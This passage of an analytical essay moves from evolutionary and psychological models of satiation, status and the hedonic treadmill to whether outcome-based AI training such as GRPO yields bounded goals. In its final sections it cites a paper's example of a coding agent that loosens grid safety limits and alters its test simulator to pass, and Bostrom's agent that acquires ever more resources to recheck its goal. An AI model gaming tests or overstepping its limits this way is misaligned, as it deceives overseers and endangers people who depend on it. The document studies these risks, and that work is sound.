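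An earlier version of the paper, *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk* (Robson, 1990), gives a simple case. A person's utility is u(w) + λF(w), where u(w) is the direct benefit of wealth w, F(w) is the share of people who are poorer, and λ is how much rank matters. The curvature of the total is u″(w) + λf′(w), where f(w) is the density of people at wealth w. The first term is always negative because the direct benefit flattens as wealth rises. The second is positive wherever the density rises with wealth, so if λ is large enough, utility can steepen there.

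In the following invented example, overtaking one percent of the population is worth one unit of utility.

| Increase in wealth | Direct gain | Share of people overtaken | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 50 | 5% | 55 |
| 10 to 20 | 21 | 10% | 31 |
| 20 to 30 | 16 | 40% | 56 |
| 30 to 40 | 13 | 30% | 43 |
| 40 to 50 | 12 | 10% | 22 |

The direct gains shrink at every step, but the total gain rises from 31 to 56 when a person moves into the crowded middle, where a little more money takes him past many people. Someone with a wealth of 20 should accept an even chance of ending up with 10 or 30, because he would gain 56 if he won and lose 31 if he lost. Someone with 40 should refuse a similar bet.

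Returns steepen in the lower half of this distribution, not near the top. Robson shows that this must be so when rank enters utility in this way and most people are clustered around one level of wealth. For returns to steepen near the top, as in the example of the fertile females, the top ranks must be worth disproportionately more. *Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk-Taking* (Ray and Robson, 2012) describes the 1992 argument in these terms, with a utility that flattens with wealth but steepens with status.

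Their own model requires no assumption about how utility curves as status rises. If people's wealth converges, a small increase in spending moves someone past almost everybody, so people gamble. Each generation starts with equal wealth, but the gambling makes consumption unequal. The gambling is inefficient overall because one person's rise in status is another's fall.

This is a theory of utility, and selection is relevant only if rank helped our ancestors reproduce. Robson tells a light-hearted story in which the caveman who killed the largest mammoth got the most desirable dinner companion. If something like that happened, the earlier argument that utility should copy expected offspring would lead us to expect the desire for wealth to grow stronger with wealth over part of the range. That desire would also depend on other people's wealth, so a person could become richer without getting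 any closer to having enough.

### Does the desire for status satiate?

In 2015, Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland reviewed research on the desire for status, which they defined as respect, admiration and voluntary deference from others. They concluded that this desire is a fundamental human motive, because people's well-being and health seem to depend on their status, and because people in different cultures monitor it closely and react strongly when someone threatens it. The desire could still satiate, since hunger is also universal, and an animal that reacts strongly to losing food may still stop eating when it is full.

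In 2020, Zhechen Wang, Jolanda Jetten and Niklas Steffens asked more directly whether people who have more also want more. They found that people of higher social class had a stronger desire for wealth and status, the opposite of what we would expect if the desire faded as people gained status. But this doesn't show that gaining status strengthened anyone's desire, because people who want it more may be more likely to rise.

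A better test would follow the same people as their status rose and fell. If the desire for status satiates, it should weaken after a promotion and recover after a demotion. The study should also track whom people compare themselves with, because a promotion might change their reference point. On present evidence, the desire for status doesn't seem to fade with success as hunger fades with food, though nobody seems to have shown that it has no limit.

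Neither answer would refute the theory by itself. If each step in rank brought at least as much fitness as the one before, premise 2 would predict a desire that didn't fade, and only the general claim that wants satiate would be wrong. If the desire did fade, drawbacks like those the top baboons face could explain it. But a theory that can explain both results predicts neither unless someone measures the returns to rank separately from the desire.

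That would be easier with animals. In groups where females become fertile one at a time, first place is worth much more than second, but where many are fertile at once, the top few males should do about equally well. If males fought as hard for first place in the second kind of group as in the first, generation after generation, and security and food didn't explain it, that would be strong evidence against premise 2.

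## Boredom, habituation and standards that rise with success

Boredom is mostly a desire to stop what one is doing, whereas hunger, sexual desire and ambition are desires for something in particular. People get bored even with activities that fill no store in the body. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* defines boredom as an unpleasant state that comes from being unable to engage in satisfying activity, usually in monotonous surroundings. Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, note that people will often give up money or time to avoid mental effort, yet they also get bored when they can't use their minds.

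Selection might favor a feeling that drives an animal away from something safe and still rewarding because staying has an opportunity cost. A person can attend to only a few things at once, so attending to one task means giving up the chance to do others. In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues applied this idea to mental effort. *When do we experience effort?*, which rejects their account, quotes their description of felt effort as "the conscious, experienced measurement of the costs" of carrying on, especially the opportunity cost. According to *Superior frontal regions reflect the dynamics of task engagement*, their account holds that the expected benefit of giving a task full attention falls with experience, so the felt cost grows. *On the Function of Boredom* gives boredom a similar role. As the emotions that a goal arouses weaken, boredom prompts people to pursue a different goal, even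 one that might make them feel worse.

An older explanation of mental fatigue is that mental work uses up some resource, perhaps glucose. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, point out that vision accounts for some of the brain's largest demands for glucose, so if using glucose caused fatigue, recognising faces ought to be more tiring than long multiplication. Better pay should also speed people up again if they slowed down because something else had become more worthwhile, but under the older explanation it couldn't replenish the depleted resource.

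### The value of looking elsewhere

Agrawal and colleagues argue that an opportunity-cost theory has to specify what the alternatives are and why their value grows while a person works. They explain boredom in terms of exploration. In their model, the value of an option is the reward it should bring now plus the value of information, or how much trying it would improve later choices. They explain mental fatigue separately, as a sign that resting, and going over past experience while at rest, would improve later decisions.

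Suppose an animal chooses between two options each turn. One always gives a reward of 1. The other's reward starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 every turn with equal probability, whether or not the animal tries it. Its expected reward stays at 0, so the animal gets 1 less on average by trying it. But the reward may have risen above 1, in which case the animal could switch to that option.

After one turn, the second option can't be worth more than 1, so there is no point in checking it. After two turns, it has a 1/4 chance of being worth 2, so being able to switch adds an average of 0.25 per turn. That average rises to 0.44 after four turns and 0.59 after six. If the animal will have three more turns after checking, checking gains it an average of 0.75 after two turns, which is less than it gives up to check, and 1.31 after four turns, which is more. The animal should therefore stay with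 the first option for a few turns and then check the second.

In the model, the animal should get restless even though the first option paid 1 throughout, as long as an alternative might have become better. This is more like the mouse that abandons its seeds because of an owl than a mouse that stops eating because it is full, and it only weakly supports the idea that wants fade because fitness returns flatten.

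Information does have diminishing returns, though. Someone who has mastered a task learns almost nothing from repeating it, so any attraction that came from the chance to learn should fade, as premise 1 implies. This might also explain some habituation. In experiments that Lloyd and colleagues describe, animals that worked only to switch on a light soon slowed down, and after the first few times they presumably had little left to learn from it.

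A short break could help distinguish boredom from satiation. In the model, a bored animal that checks the alternative and finds it worse should go straight back to its original activity with its interest restored, whereas an animal that has just eaten its fill will still be full after a brief look around.

Agrawal and colleagues draw on three experiments that Geana and colleagues published in 2016. In the first, people predicted each number in a series, all between 0 and 100, before it appeared. In one condition, the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so people could learn to guess well. In another, every number was equally likely, so there was nothing to learn. In a third, the numbers clustered but the experimenters told people each answer in advance. People reported more boredom as the task went on, and their boredom was inversely related to changes in their prediction errors, a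 rough measure of how much they were learning.

In the second experiment, people could move between the three tasks. They would have earned the most by staying with the task where they already knew the answers, but they spent the most time predicting the clustered numbers, apparently willing to earn less to learn something.

The third experiment is the most relevant to opportunity cost. People chose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs, knowing that another task would follow. Those who expected a more interesting task found the first one more boring, and people who were more bored explored more. Nobody could leave early, so the better task wasn't a missed opportunity. This suggests that boredom follows a rough estimate of what else there is to do. Agrawal and colleagues give the direction of these results but not their size, so it's unclear how much of people's boredom the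 account explains.

*Psychological time as information* proposes instead that boredom is a warning that the mind has less to process than it needs to work well. This explains why easy, repetitive work is boring, but not why a task would be more boring when something better comes after it, because the amount to process is the same. It also has difficulty explaining why people get bored when they have too much to process. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment in which people found a comprehension task more boring when there was a distracting noise.

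People may also want variety for its own sake. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* found that people avoided the more monotonous of two options, and that the entropy, or unpredictability, of what they had experienced predicted their choices well. But entropy can't be the whole explanation, because Geana and colleagues' participants spent the most time on numbers that clustered, which have less entropy than numbers that are all equally likely. People seem to want unpredictability mainly when they can learn from it.

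### Why pleasure fades when life improves

Boredom can explain why someone leaves a pleasant activity, but not why a pay rise that delighted them in January feels ordinary by June. This effect is usually called the "hedonic treadmill". Economists who study it have an explanation that starts from the limits of perception and doesn't depend on diminishing fitness returns or better alternatives.

Robson and Robalino compare the brain to a voltmeter with several ranges. On a range that is too high, the needle barely moves, and on one that is too low, it sticks at the top. Brain activity is similarly limited and noisy, so an animal can't distinguish finely between all possible outcomes and does best to concentrate on those it usually encounters.

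In their model, an individual chooses between two outcomes drawn at random from the same distribution, and selection favours choosing the larger. The individual has N thresholds, which divide the range of outcomes into N + 1 intervals, and it perceives only which interval an outcome falls in. It chooses correctly when the two outcomes fall in different intervals, but when they fall in the same one, it has to guess and is wrong half the time.

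Suppose a share p of outcomes fall below a single threshold. Two outcomes both fall below it with probability p² and both fall above it with probability (1 − p)². In either case the individual has to guess and is wrong half the time, so the chance of a mistake is ½p² + ½(1 − p)². This is smallest, at 25%, when p is ½, which puts the threshold at the median. If 80% of outcomes fell below the threshold, the chance of a mistake would be 34%.

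With N thresholds, the best arrangement makes an outcome equally likely to fall in each of the N + 1 intervals. Two outcomes then share an interval with probability 1/(N + 1), and the chance of a mistake is half that, 1/(2(N + 1)). This is 12.5% with three thresholds and 5% with nine, which divide outcomes into tenths. Adding thresholds always improves accuracy, but it presumably uses more of the brain's resources.

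The model treats an outcome's utility as the number of thresholds it exceeds. Utility therefore rises most steeply where thresholds are densest, which is where outcomes are common. If most outcomes cluster around one amount, the curve is S-shaped, like those Stauffer and colleagues found for juice. It flattens at the top because large outcomes are rare, even if each extra drop adds as much to fitness as the last.

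The best thresholds depend on the environment, so they have to move when it changes. Robson and Robalino describe a simple rule for moving them. Whenever an outcome falls in an interval, the thresholds on either side move a small step towards each other. Intervals that contain many outcomes shrink and the others stretch, until an outcome is about equally likely to fall in any of them.

A simulation with nine thresholds switched abruptly to better outcomes after 20,000 of its 100,000 rounds. Before the change, all outcomes between 0 and 1 were equally likely. Afterwards, high outcomes were much more common, and the average rose from 0.5 to 0.83. The figures below follow from those two distributions.

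| Stage | Average outcome | Average number of thresholds exceeded | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5% |
| Just after it | 0.83 | 7.8 | 14% |
| Once the thresholds have moved | 0.83 | 4.5 | 5% |

The individual is delighted at first but makes almost three times as many mistakes, because most outcomes now fall in the top few intervals. Moving the thresholds corrects the mistakes and ends the delight. In the simulation, as in the table, average utility returned to its old level even though the improvement was permanent.

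Steady improvement has a more lasting effect. Suppose a single threshold moves up one step after each outcome above it and down one step after each outcome below it, while outcomes rise on average by a tenth of a step per round. To keep up, the threshold must move up 55% of the time and down 45% of the time. The individual is therefore satisfied slightly more often than not for as long as things keep improving, and the effect reverses when they get steadily worse. Robson and Robalino suggest that this may be one reason workers like wages that rise over time.

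### Expectations as a reference point

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, reach a similar conclusion by treating happiness as an incentive. They argue that selection favours measuring success against a reference point that adjusts to what the individual could achieve. Happiness then varies widely but always returns to its long-term average. An earlier draft, *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness* (2004), sets out the simplest version, in which happiness has fixed upper and lower limits and a person's results depend on both effort and luck.

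A person has the greatest incentive to try hard when they get maximum happiness for results above what their best effort should produce on average, and minimum happiness for anything less. For example, a forager might find 10 units of food on average when trying hard and 9 when taking it easy, with luck varying both amounts along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

| Reference point | Chance of being happy with full effort | Chance of being happy with less effort | Difference |
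|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98% | 93% | 4 points |
| 10 | 50% | 31% | 19 points |
| 14 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.7 points |

A forager has much reason to make an effort only when its standard is near what it can realistically expect. If the standard is much lower, the forager is happy even when it makes little effort, and if it is much higher, there is little point in trying. When food becomes easier to find, the standard has to rise, or the forager will have less reason to try.

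This closely resembles Robson and Robalino's model with a single threshold, because the average and the median are the same on a bell curve. The reference point also depends on other people's success, which is evidence about what is possible. According to the draft, people get used to their standing relative to others as well as to their own income. If that's right, both envy of a neighbour's success and the pleasure of overtaking the neighbour should fade.

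### Why people don't see it coming

If people reliably get used to improvements, it's odd that they don't expect to. In 1998, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in Michigan and Los Angeles were about equally satisfied with their lives, but the Michigan students thought people in Los Angeles would be more satisfied. Psychologists distinguish between decision utility, which guides a choice, and experienced utility, which is how the result feels. Schkade and Kahneman concluded that people who rely on decision utility may be making a mistake.

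Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue instead that selection would favour the mismatch. They assume, as in the models above, that utility has limits and that individuals make errors when two utilities are close, so selection favours adjusting the scale after each major change in circumstances. But an individual that foresaw the adjustment would have much less reason to seek the change.

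Suppose a bird in a poor valley finds between 0 and 10 grams of food on each trip, with every amount equally likely, and would find between 10 and 20 in a rich valley. Its threshold settles at the median, which is 5 grams in the poor valley and 15 in the rich one, so it will be satisfied with half of its trips in either valley. If it decided whether to move by how satisfied it would eventually be, it would stay in the poor valley, even though it would find three times as much food on average in the rich one. A bird that compared the valleys using a threshold of 10 grams would move, and could then raise its threshold to 15 to choose well between the rich valley's bushes.

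The bird's optimism isn't an error in terms of fitness. Robson and Samuelson ask whether it is an error for a person who cares about being happy, but they don't claim that selection answers that question. Their model also doesn't show that the Michigan students' predictions arose in this way. The students may just have been thinking too much about the weather, which is closer to Schkade and Kahneman's explanation.

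### Full every evening, but never satisfied

The bird in the rich valley still stops eating each evening when it has had enough, because its hunger depends on the state of its body and fades with each meal. But its standard for a good find depends on what it has been finding, so that standard has risen. A cluster of berries that was an excellent find in the old valley is now hardly worth landing for. An animal like this can be sated by each meal without becoming more satisfied over its life.

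With food, satiation and rising standards limit each other, because a bird can get fussier about berries but can't eat much more in a day. Wealth and status have no such limit. If someone's standard for income always moves to the middle of their recent earnings, no income will satisfy them for long, no matter how quickly the fitness benefit of each extra pound earned shrinks.

The models only partly justify that last step. Robson and Robalino assume that a larger outcome is always better for fitness, so it always helps to distinguish between outcomes at the new level. If fitness had a ceiling, choosing the larger of two outcomes above it would bring no benefit, and selection would not favour thresholds that moved up there. Their adjustment rule would move the thresholds up anyway, because it minimises the number of mistakes, not the fitness lost to them. A person who is still dissatisfied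 far above any level that mattered to their ancestors' reproduction could therefore have a mechanism that worked well over the ancestral range and keeps raising the thresholds beyond it.

National data on income and life satisfaction suggest that standards rise with success, but they are hard to interpret. Richer people tend to report greater life satisfaction than poorer people in the same country, but there is less evidence that satisfaction rises as the whole country gets richer. This pattern would appear if people based their standards on the incomes around them, but also if they desired rank, as in Robson's earlier work on status.

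### Agents that learn from dissatisfaction

In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) used simulations to test whether rising standards are useful. Their agents learned by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of the value of each action in each place. The researchers scored every agent by the actual reward it collected, but the signal it learned from could include up to three parts: the actual reward, the reward minus what the agent already expected from that action, and the reward minus a fixed aspiration level. The second part is a form of habituation, since it shrinks as good results become familiar. The researchers searched for the best mixture in each environment, much as selection might.

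In one environment, a grid of 49 squares, one square contained food worth 1 per step, and an agent that found it could stay there. Over 2,500 steps, agents that learned only from the actual reward collected an average of 1,322, while agents that learned only from how the reward compared with an aspiration of 0.9 collected 2,097.

In a corridor of four squares with food at the far end, comparing rewards with an aspiration helps an agent explore. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 counts an empty square as −0.95. Its estimate for that square drops below zero, while its estimate for the next, untried square is still zero, so it moves on. An agent that learns from the actual reward gets 0 in every empty square and has no reason to prefer a new one to an old one, so it wanders at random until it finds the food. Aspiration therefore has much the same effect as boredom, making familiar, unrewarding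 places steadily less attractive.

Both kinds of dissatisfaction helped when the food moved to a new corner every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, agents that learned from the actual reward collected 840, those with an aspiration collected 2,669, and those with both an aspiration and habituation collected 2,846. In a corridor where the food moves, an agent that learns from the actual reward values the food square at about 100, because it expects a reward of 1 at every future step, with later steps counting slightly less. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 gains only 0.05 per step and values the square at about 5, and adding habituation reduces this to about 1. When the food disappears, the first agent takes a long time to lower its estimate and stays in the empty square, while the others soon leave because their estimates were lower to begin with.

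In another set of simulations, agents chose repeatedly among ten options with uncertain payoffs. Some had an aspiration that the researchers could change over time. The table shows the average total reward.

| How the options paid | Actual reward only | Fixed aspiration | Changing aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | 4,384 | 4,649 | 4,796 |
| Clearly different, reshuffled halfway | 4,191 | 4,561 | 4,559 |
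| Almost the same | 4,792 | 4,786 | 4,791 |
| Drifting constantly | 32,220 | 30,880 | 34,609 |

When the options were almost the same, comparison didn't improve the agents' choices and left them more dissatisfied throughout, if the signal they learned from is a fair measure of satisfaction, as Dubey and colleagues loosely assume. When the payoffs drifted, agents with a fixed aspiration did worse than agents with none, although totals varied widely between runs (standard deviation about 10,000). When the options were clearly different and stable, a standard algorithm that gives a bonus to options it knows little about collected 4,876, more than any agent with an aspiration. The agents with an aspiration did better than that algorithm once the payoffs had been reshuffled, but it isn't designed for changing payoffs.

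Too high an aspiration could also make an agent avoid what it was looking for. In a larger grid with a single food square, reaching the food sent the agent back to the start. Agents with a fixed aspiration became more and more averse to the starting squares, which never gave any reward, and some began to avoid the food so as not to return there. One agent next to the food took three steps to reach it instead of one. Adding habituation prevented this, because an agent that expects a place to be bad is less disappointed when it is. Lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through also helped, raising the average total from 132 to 145.

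These environments favour dissatisfaction in that food is worth as much on the thousandth visit as on the first. No agent ever has enough, and more effort always brings more reward, so the simulations can't show whether a rising standard would still help an animal that had nothing more to gain. They also leave out comparison with other agents, since the researchers set every aspiration level themselves.

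The agents that collected the most reward when payoffs drifted had an aspiration that began at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 at every step. But the signal they learned from fell steadily, because their aspiration rose faster than their rewards.

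## Whether outcome-based training puts a ceiling on what AI systems pursue

The agents in Dubey and colleagues' simulations could always collect more by carrying on, but developers of large AI models usually set tasks that end. A model fixing a bug in a program gets its reward when the program passes its tests, and it can't get the same reward twice. Even so, a system trained this way may not learn when it has done enough.

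There are four places where a ceiling might sit, and a ceiling in one of them doesn't guarantee a ceiling in the next.

| Place | What a ceiling there means for a bug-fixing system | Why the next place may lack one |
|---|---|---|
| The score for one attempt | No attempt earns more than 1 | Training can still favour surer or faster passes |
| The pressure from training | Training stops changing the system on bugs it always fixes | The system may already have acquired a goal with no limit, such as making all code as reliable as possible |
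| The system's goals | The system wants only this bug fixed | It may never be certain that the bug is gone |
| Its behaviour in use | The system stops working on the bug | |

Software can halt an AI system that would otherwise have carried on, so the system's behaviour may have a limit even if its goals have none.

### What developers reward

In 2025 and 2026, developers often trained models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The simplest reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so it is bounded. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes using checked rewards to train agents that operate other software.

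Other scores a developer could reward have no natural maximum, such as a program's speed or the profit an agent makes in a simulated shop. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent whose reward might count the tests it passes, come from a model of people's choices between pairs of results, or combine several such measures. The count can't exceed the number of tests, but a score learned from people's choices may have no maximum.

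A bounded score also limits only what a system can earn on each attempt. If the system came to care about its total score, it could always gain by taking on more tasks.

Developers can limit how long an attempt lasts, in words, steps or minutes, or subtract a little from the score for length. With a limit of 100 steps and no penalty, a pass after 99 steps scores the same as a pass after 20, so the system has a reason to finish in time but none to finish early. A penalty gives it a reason to finish early, because each step lowers the score.

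### When every attempt succeeds

Whether training keeps changing a system that already passes depends on how the algorithm uses the scores. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

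Here are the advantages for groups of eight attempts with pass/fail scores.

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Sum of all eight, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.9 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

The training pressure falls as the system improves and disappears when every attempt in a group passes, because no attempt is then better than the group's average. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the general proof for pass/fail scores. In practice the pressure fades gradually, since a system that passes 99% of the time will still fail at least once in about 8% of groups of eight attempts.

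This looks like the flattening that premise 1 requires, but the pressure also disappears when all eight attempts fail. That differs from satiation, because an animal that can't find any food isn't sated. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the result a "natural curriculum", in which the system learns only from tasks at the edge of its ability.

Groups with identical scores seem to be common. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which studies agents that operate apps through the screen, reports that such groups persisted throughout training and tended to become more frequent. For developers, they are mostly a waste. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) points out that making a fixed number of attempts at every question uses computing power on questions that teach the system nothing.

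Developers therefore look for ways to maintain training pressure. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several, including DAPO, a method that detects groups with identical scores and replaces them with other tasks. Under DAPO, the pressure ends for a mastered task, but the system still faces pressure from harder ones.

Another approach is to add invented failures to the real attempts. With two added to eight real passes, each pass gets an advantage of +0.5, so training keeps reinforcing all of them. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tested this on a small model and found that every version did worse than ordinary GRPO. All passes got the same reinforcement, whatever the quality of their reasoning, so the system learned nothing about which were better. But the method does show that training can keep reinforcing behavior indefinitely even when the score is bounded.

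A finely graded score has a similar effect. If eight attempts score from 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1, GRPO still reinforces the ones above average. The pressure ends when all the attempts tie, and a maximum score matters mainly because it makes ties likely.

The same contrast appears in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which compares GRPO with evolution strategies, a method closer to natural selection. Evolution strategies make slightly altered copies of a model, score each on a batch of tasks, and shift the model towards the best-scoring copies. Each copy had a graded score on ten tasks, so ties between copies were unlikely even when the model had mastered some of the tasks. GRPO had only 30 tasks and repeated each about 80 times, so it could easily have run out of tasks to learn from. The paper gives this as the reason GRPO needs a larger set of tasks, but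 didn't measure how many of GRPO's groups of attempts had tied.

### Nothing teaches the system to stop

Suppose that eight attempts all fix a bug, but four stop as soon as the tests pass and four run the tests another fifty times. All eight score 1, so all the advantages are zero and the scores make neither behaviour more or less likely. Some versions of GRPO also penalise the system for drifting from an earlier version of itself. In a tied group, only this penalty has any effect, and it pushes the system back towards its earlier behaviour, whether or not that included stopping.

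Earlier in training, when some attempts still failed, extra checking probably helped. OpenAI trained o1, a model it released in 2024, by reinforcing chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, and o1 learned to notice its errors and backtrack. In his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this training also made o1 so persistent.

The system learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. Whatever it learns about a task from pass/fail scores therefore comes from the period when some attempts failed, which is when more effort was most likely to help. Although the system also has periods when every attempt succeeds, it doesn't learn from them, so it may be no better at stopping than an animal whose ancestors never had too much.

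A small penalty for length changes this. Suppose each check subtracts 0.01, all eight attempts pass, and four of them use one check while the other four use three. The scores are 0.99 and 0.97, with an average of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1, exactly as if half the attempts had failed. A penalty of 0.001 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Many versions add a tiny constant to the divisor, which weakens the effect when the differences are very small. Once the system has mastered a task, even a slight penalty on effort can become the main thing it learns from.

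### How many checks are enough?

A system with a limited goal can still have a reason to work without limit. Suppose the first draft of a program certainly contains a mistake, and each check, including any repair, halves the chance that a mistake remains. The nth check then adds 0.5ⁿ to the chance of success. The last column subtracts 0.01 for each check.

| Checks | Chance of success | Added by the last check | Chance of success minus costs |
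|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 points | 0.490 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 0.845 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1 points | 0.919 |
| 6 | 98.4% | 1.6 points | 0.924 |
| 7 | 99.2% | 0.8 points | 0.922 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 0.899 |

If a check costs 0.01, the system should stop after six, since the seventh would add less than 0.01. If checks cost nothing, another one always helps a little, and there is no best place to stop. (GRPO might teach a system to stop sooner than six, because it magnifies the penalty in groups where every attempt passes.)

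The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). *A Little Puzzle about Termination* quotes its passage about an agent that repeatedly tests whether it has achieved its goal. The benefit of further tests shrinks steeply, but the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. *Superintelligence 12*, which summarises part of Bostrom's later book, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it appears to have made them, becoming more certain is always worth more to it than doing nothing.

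The paperclip goal has a ceiling, but the agent acts on its estimated probability of having reached that ceiling, which can always rise. By contrast, a hungry animal's satiety signals, however unreliable, end the meal without any check that the nutrients have arrived.

An agent might have a similar rule, such as stopping at a 99% chance of success. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* objects that the agent would never be certain that its chance was really 99%, so it would have to keep checking. This seems right if the rule requires the true probability to reach 99%, but not if it requires only the agent's current estimate to do so, since the agent already knows its estimate. The agent's restraint would then come from a rule about its own estimates, and training on pass/fail scores alone doesn't favor such a rule.

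Bostrom's condition that no other action is worth more may not hold when the agent has other work to do. An agent with a second bug to fix should leave the first when another check adds less than starting on the second. Extra effort may also be risky, for instance if people object to an agent taking over their computers to recheck its work.

Even a tiny penalty per check can be enough to make a system stop. If the penalty is 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the system should stop after 19 checks instead of six. The number rises so little because each check halves the remaining doubt. If the chance of failure were instead 1/R for an agent with R units of computing, the best amount would be 10 units at a penalty of 0.01 per unit and 1,000 units at 0.000001. How much an agent takes therefore depends on how quickly the benefit of taking more shrinks, as well as on the penalty.

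Discounting, in which later rewards count for less, has much the same effect as a penalty on each check. If each check delays the reward and every delay makes it worth 1% less, the system should again stop after six checks. At 0.01%, it should stop after 13. Discounting limits checking this way only if the reward comes when the system finishes. A system that delivered its work first could keep checking afterwards, even with discounting, if checking and repairing carried no penalty.

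Further effort can't help an agent after a deadline, but the deadline gives it no reason to stop early. If there is time for ten checks and they carry no penalty, the agent should make all ten. It might also want more machines so that it can run a thousand checks at once. Something other than the deadline has to limit the resources it acquires before then.

### What two recent papers prove about ceilings

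Two papers from 2026 contain theorems that bear on bounded goals. Marklund and colleagues study what they call consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them. Their agent understands its environment and chooses the course of action with the highest expected score. The designer's real preferences assign each outcome a value between −1 and 1, but the designer can convey only limited information about them through the score.

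Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which they set lower than what an untrained, ineffective system would achieve. A robot controlled by random numbers probably just falls over. They prove that to stay at or above the threshold, the score must contain at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about the designer's preferences. Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach, and D is a quantity that grows as good outcomes become rarer. Roughly, the designer has to identify good outcomes and also supply enough alternatives for when the agent can't reach some of them.

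With invented numbers, if the threshold is 0.5, a typical result of pursuing an arbitrary score is worth at most 0.001, and p is one in a billion, then D is about 4 bits and the score needs about 4 billion bits, which is only half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive total because they estimate that a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to describe, and that the designer would have to list millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem gives the formula for the number of bits, but the claim that no designer could supply that many depends on those estimates.

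The theorem doesn't require the reward to be unbounded. In one example, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends partly on the number of outages. That number can't go below zero, so the reward has a ceiling. But most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. The ceiling limits how much reward the agent can gain, but the agent can still reach it by dangerous means.

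How far the theorem applies depends on its assumptions. It assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, so you learn nothing about the next blackout from knowing that one was bad. A second version lets groups of outcomes share a value, but the groups are still independent. The theorem also assumes that the score is fixed in advance, whereas real developers can revise it.

The proof also assumes that an agent chooses among equally good options by their outcomes, and never because one takes less effort. With a pass/fail score, many courses of action might be equally certain to pass, and an agent that always took the easiest would behave rather like an animal that stops eating when it is full. The proof doesn't seem to cover such an agent. Marklund and colleagues also show that an agent under limited pressure to raise its score can do better than the untrained baseline,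 even if the score contains little information. They leave open what happens when developers stop training a system before release, as they usually do, because such a system isn't explicitly maximising a score when people use it.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, consider an agent that keeps revising its own work. If the quality of the work can't exceed 1 and every round of revision improves it, the gains must shrink towards zero in the long run, because their total can't exceed the difference between the starting quality and 1. For example, an agent that starts at 0.6 can improve by 0.05 at most eight times.

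Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also consider an agent whose model stays the same while the software around it, such as its tools and tests, can change. They assume that better tools can widen what the model can do, and that any one model has some highest quality that no tools can exceed. Under these assumptions, the agent's quality eventually levels off, though it might improve quickly before then. They propose an experiment to test the first assumption but haven't run it.

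In one experiment, a coding agent had four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems. With the stronger of two models, the average quality of the best attempt so far rose by 0.156, then 0.068, then 0.029 from one round to the next. With the weaker one, it rose by 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033. The shrinking gains fit the theorem, but they might have appeared without any general ceiling, because solved problems can't improve further and the unsolved ones were presumably harder.

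Their result concerns what an agent gains by continuing, and an agent can continue for very small gains. In their experiment, the surrounding software stopped calling the model once a problem counted as solved, so a limit on behaviour came from outside the model.

### Why training might teach a system to have enough

The best reason to expect satiation in trained systems is an analogy with animals. Fitness has no ceiling, but animals become sated because food and other goods add less and less to fitness as they get more of them. Total reward in training has no ceiling either, but the resources that help a system earn it might also have diminishing returns.

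Suppose a system has 100 steps in which to fix a bug. Reading the three most relevant files raises its chance of success from 20% to 80%. Reading thirty more would raise it to 82%, except that too few steps would remain to write the repair. Training would favour attempts that read a few files and moved on. A step limit gives the system no reason to finish early, but steps spent reading can't be spent on the repair, just as the animal with only ten hours had to divide them between activities. If this happened across thousands of varied tasks, the system might learn a general habit of gathering what it needs and then turning to something else.

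An AI system may have even less reason than an animal to build up reserves. A starling that stores fat today may survive a shortage next week. Developers usually reset the environment after each training attempt, so leftover files, money or computing power don't help the system in the next one, and such training doesn't reward hoarding for its own sake.

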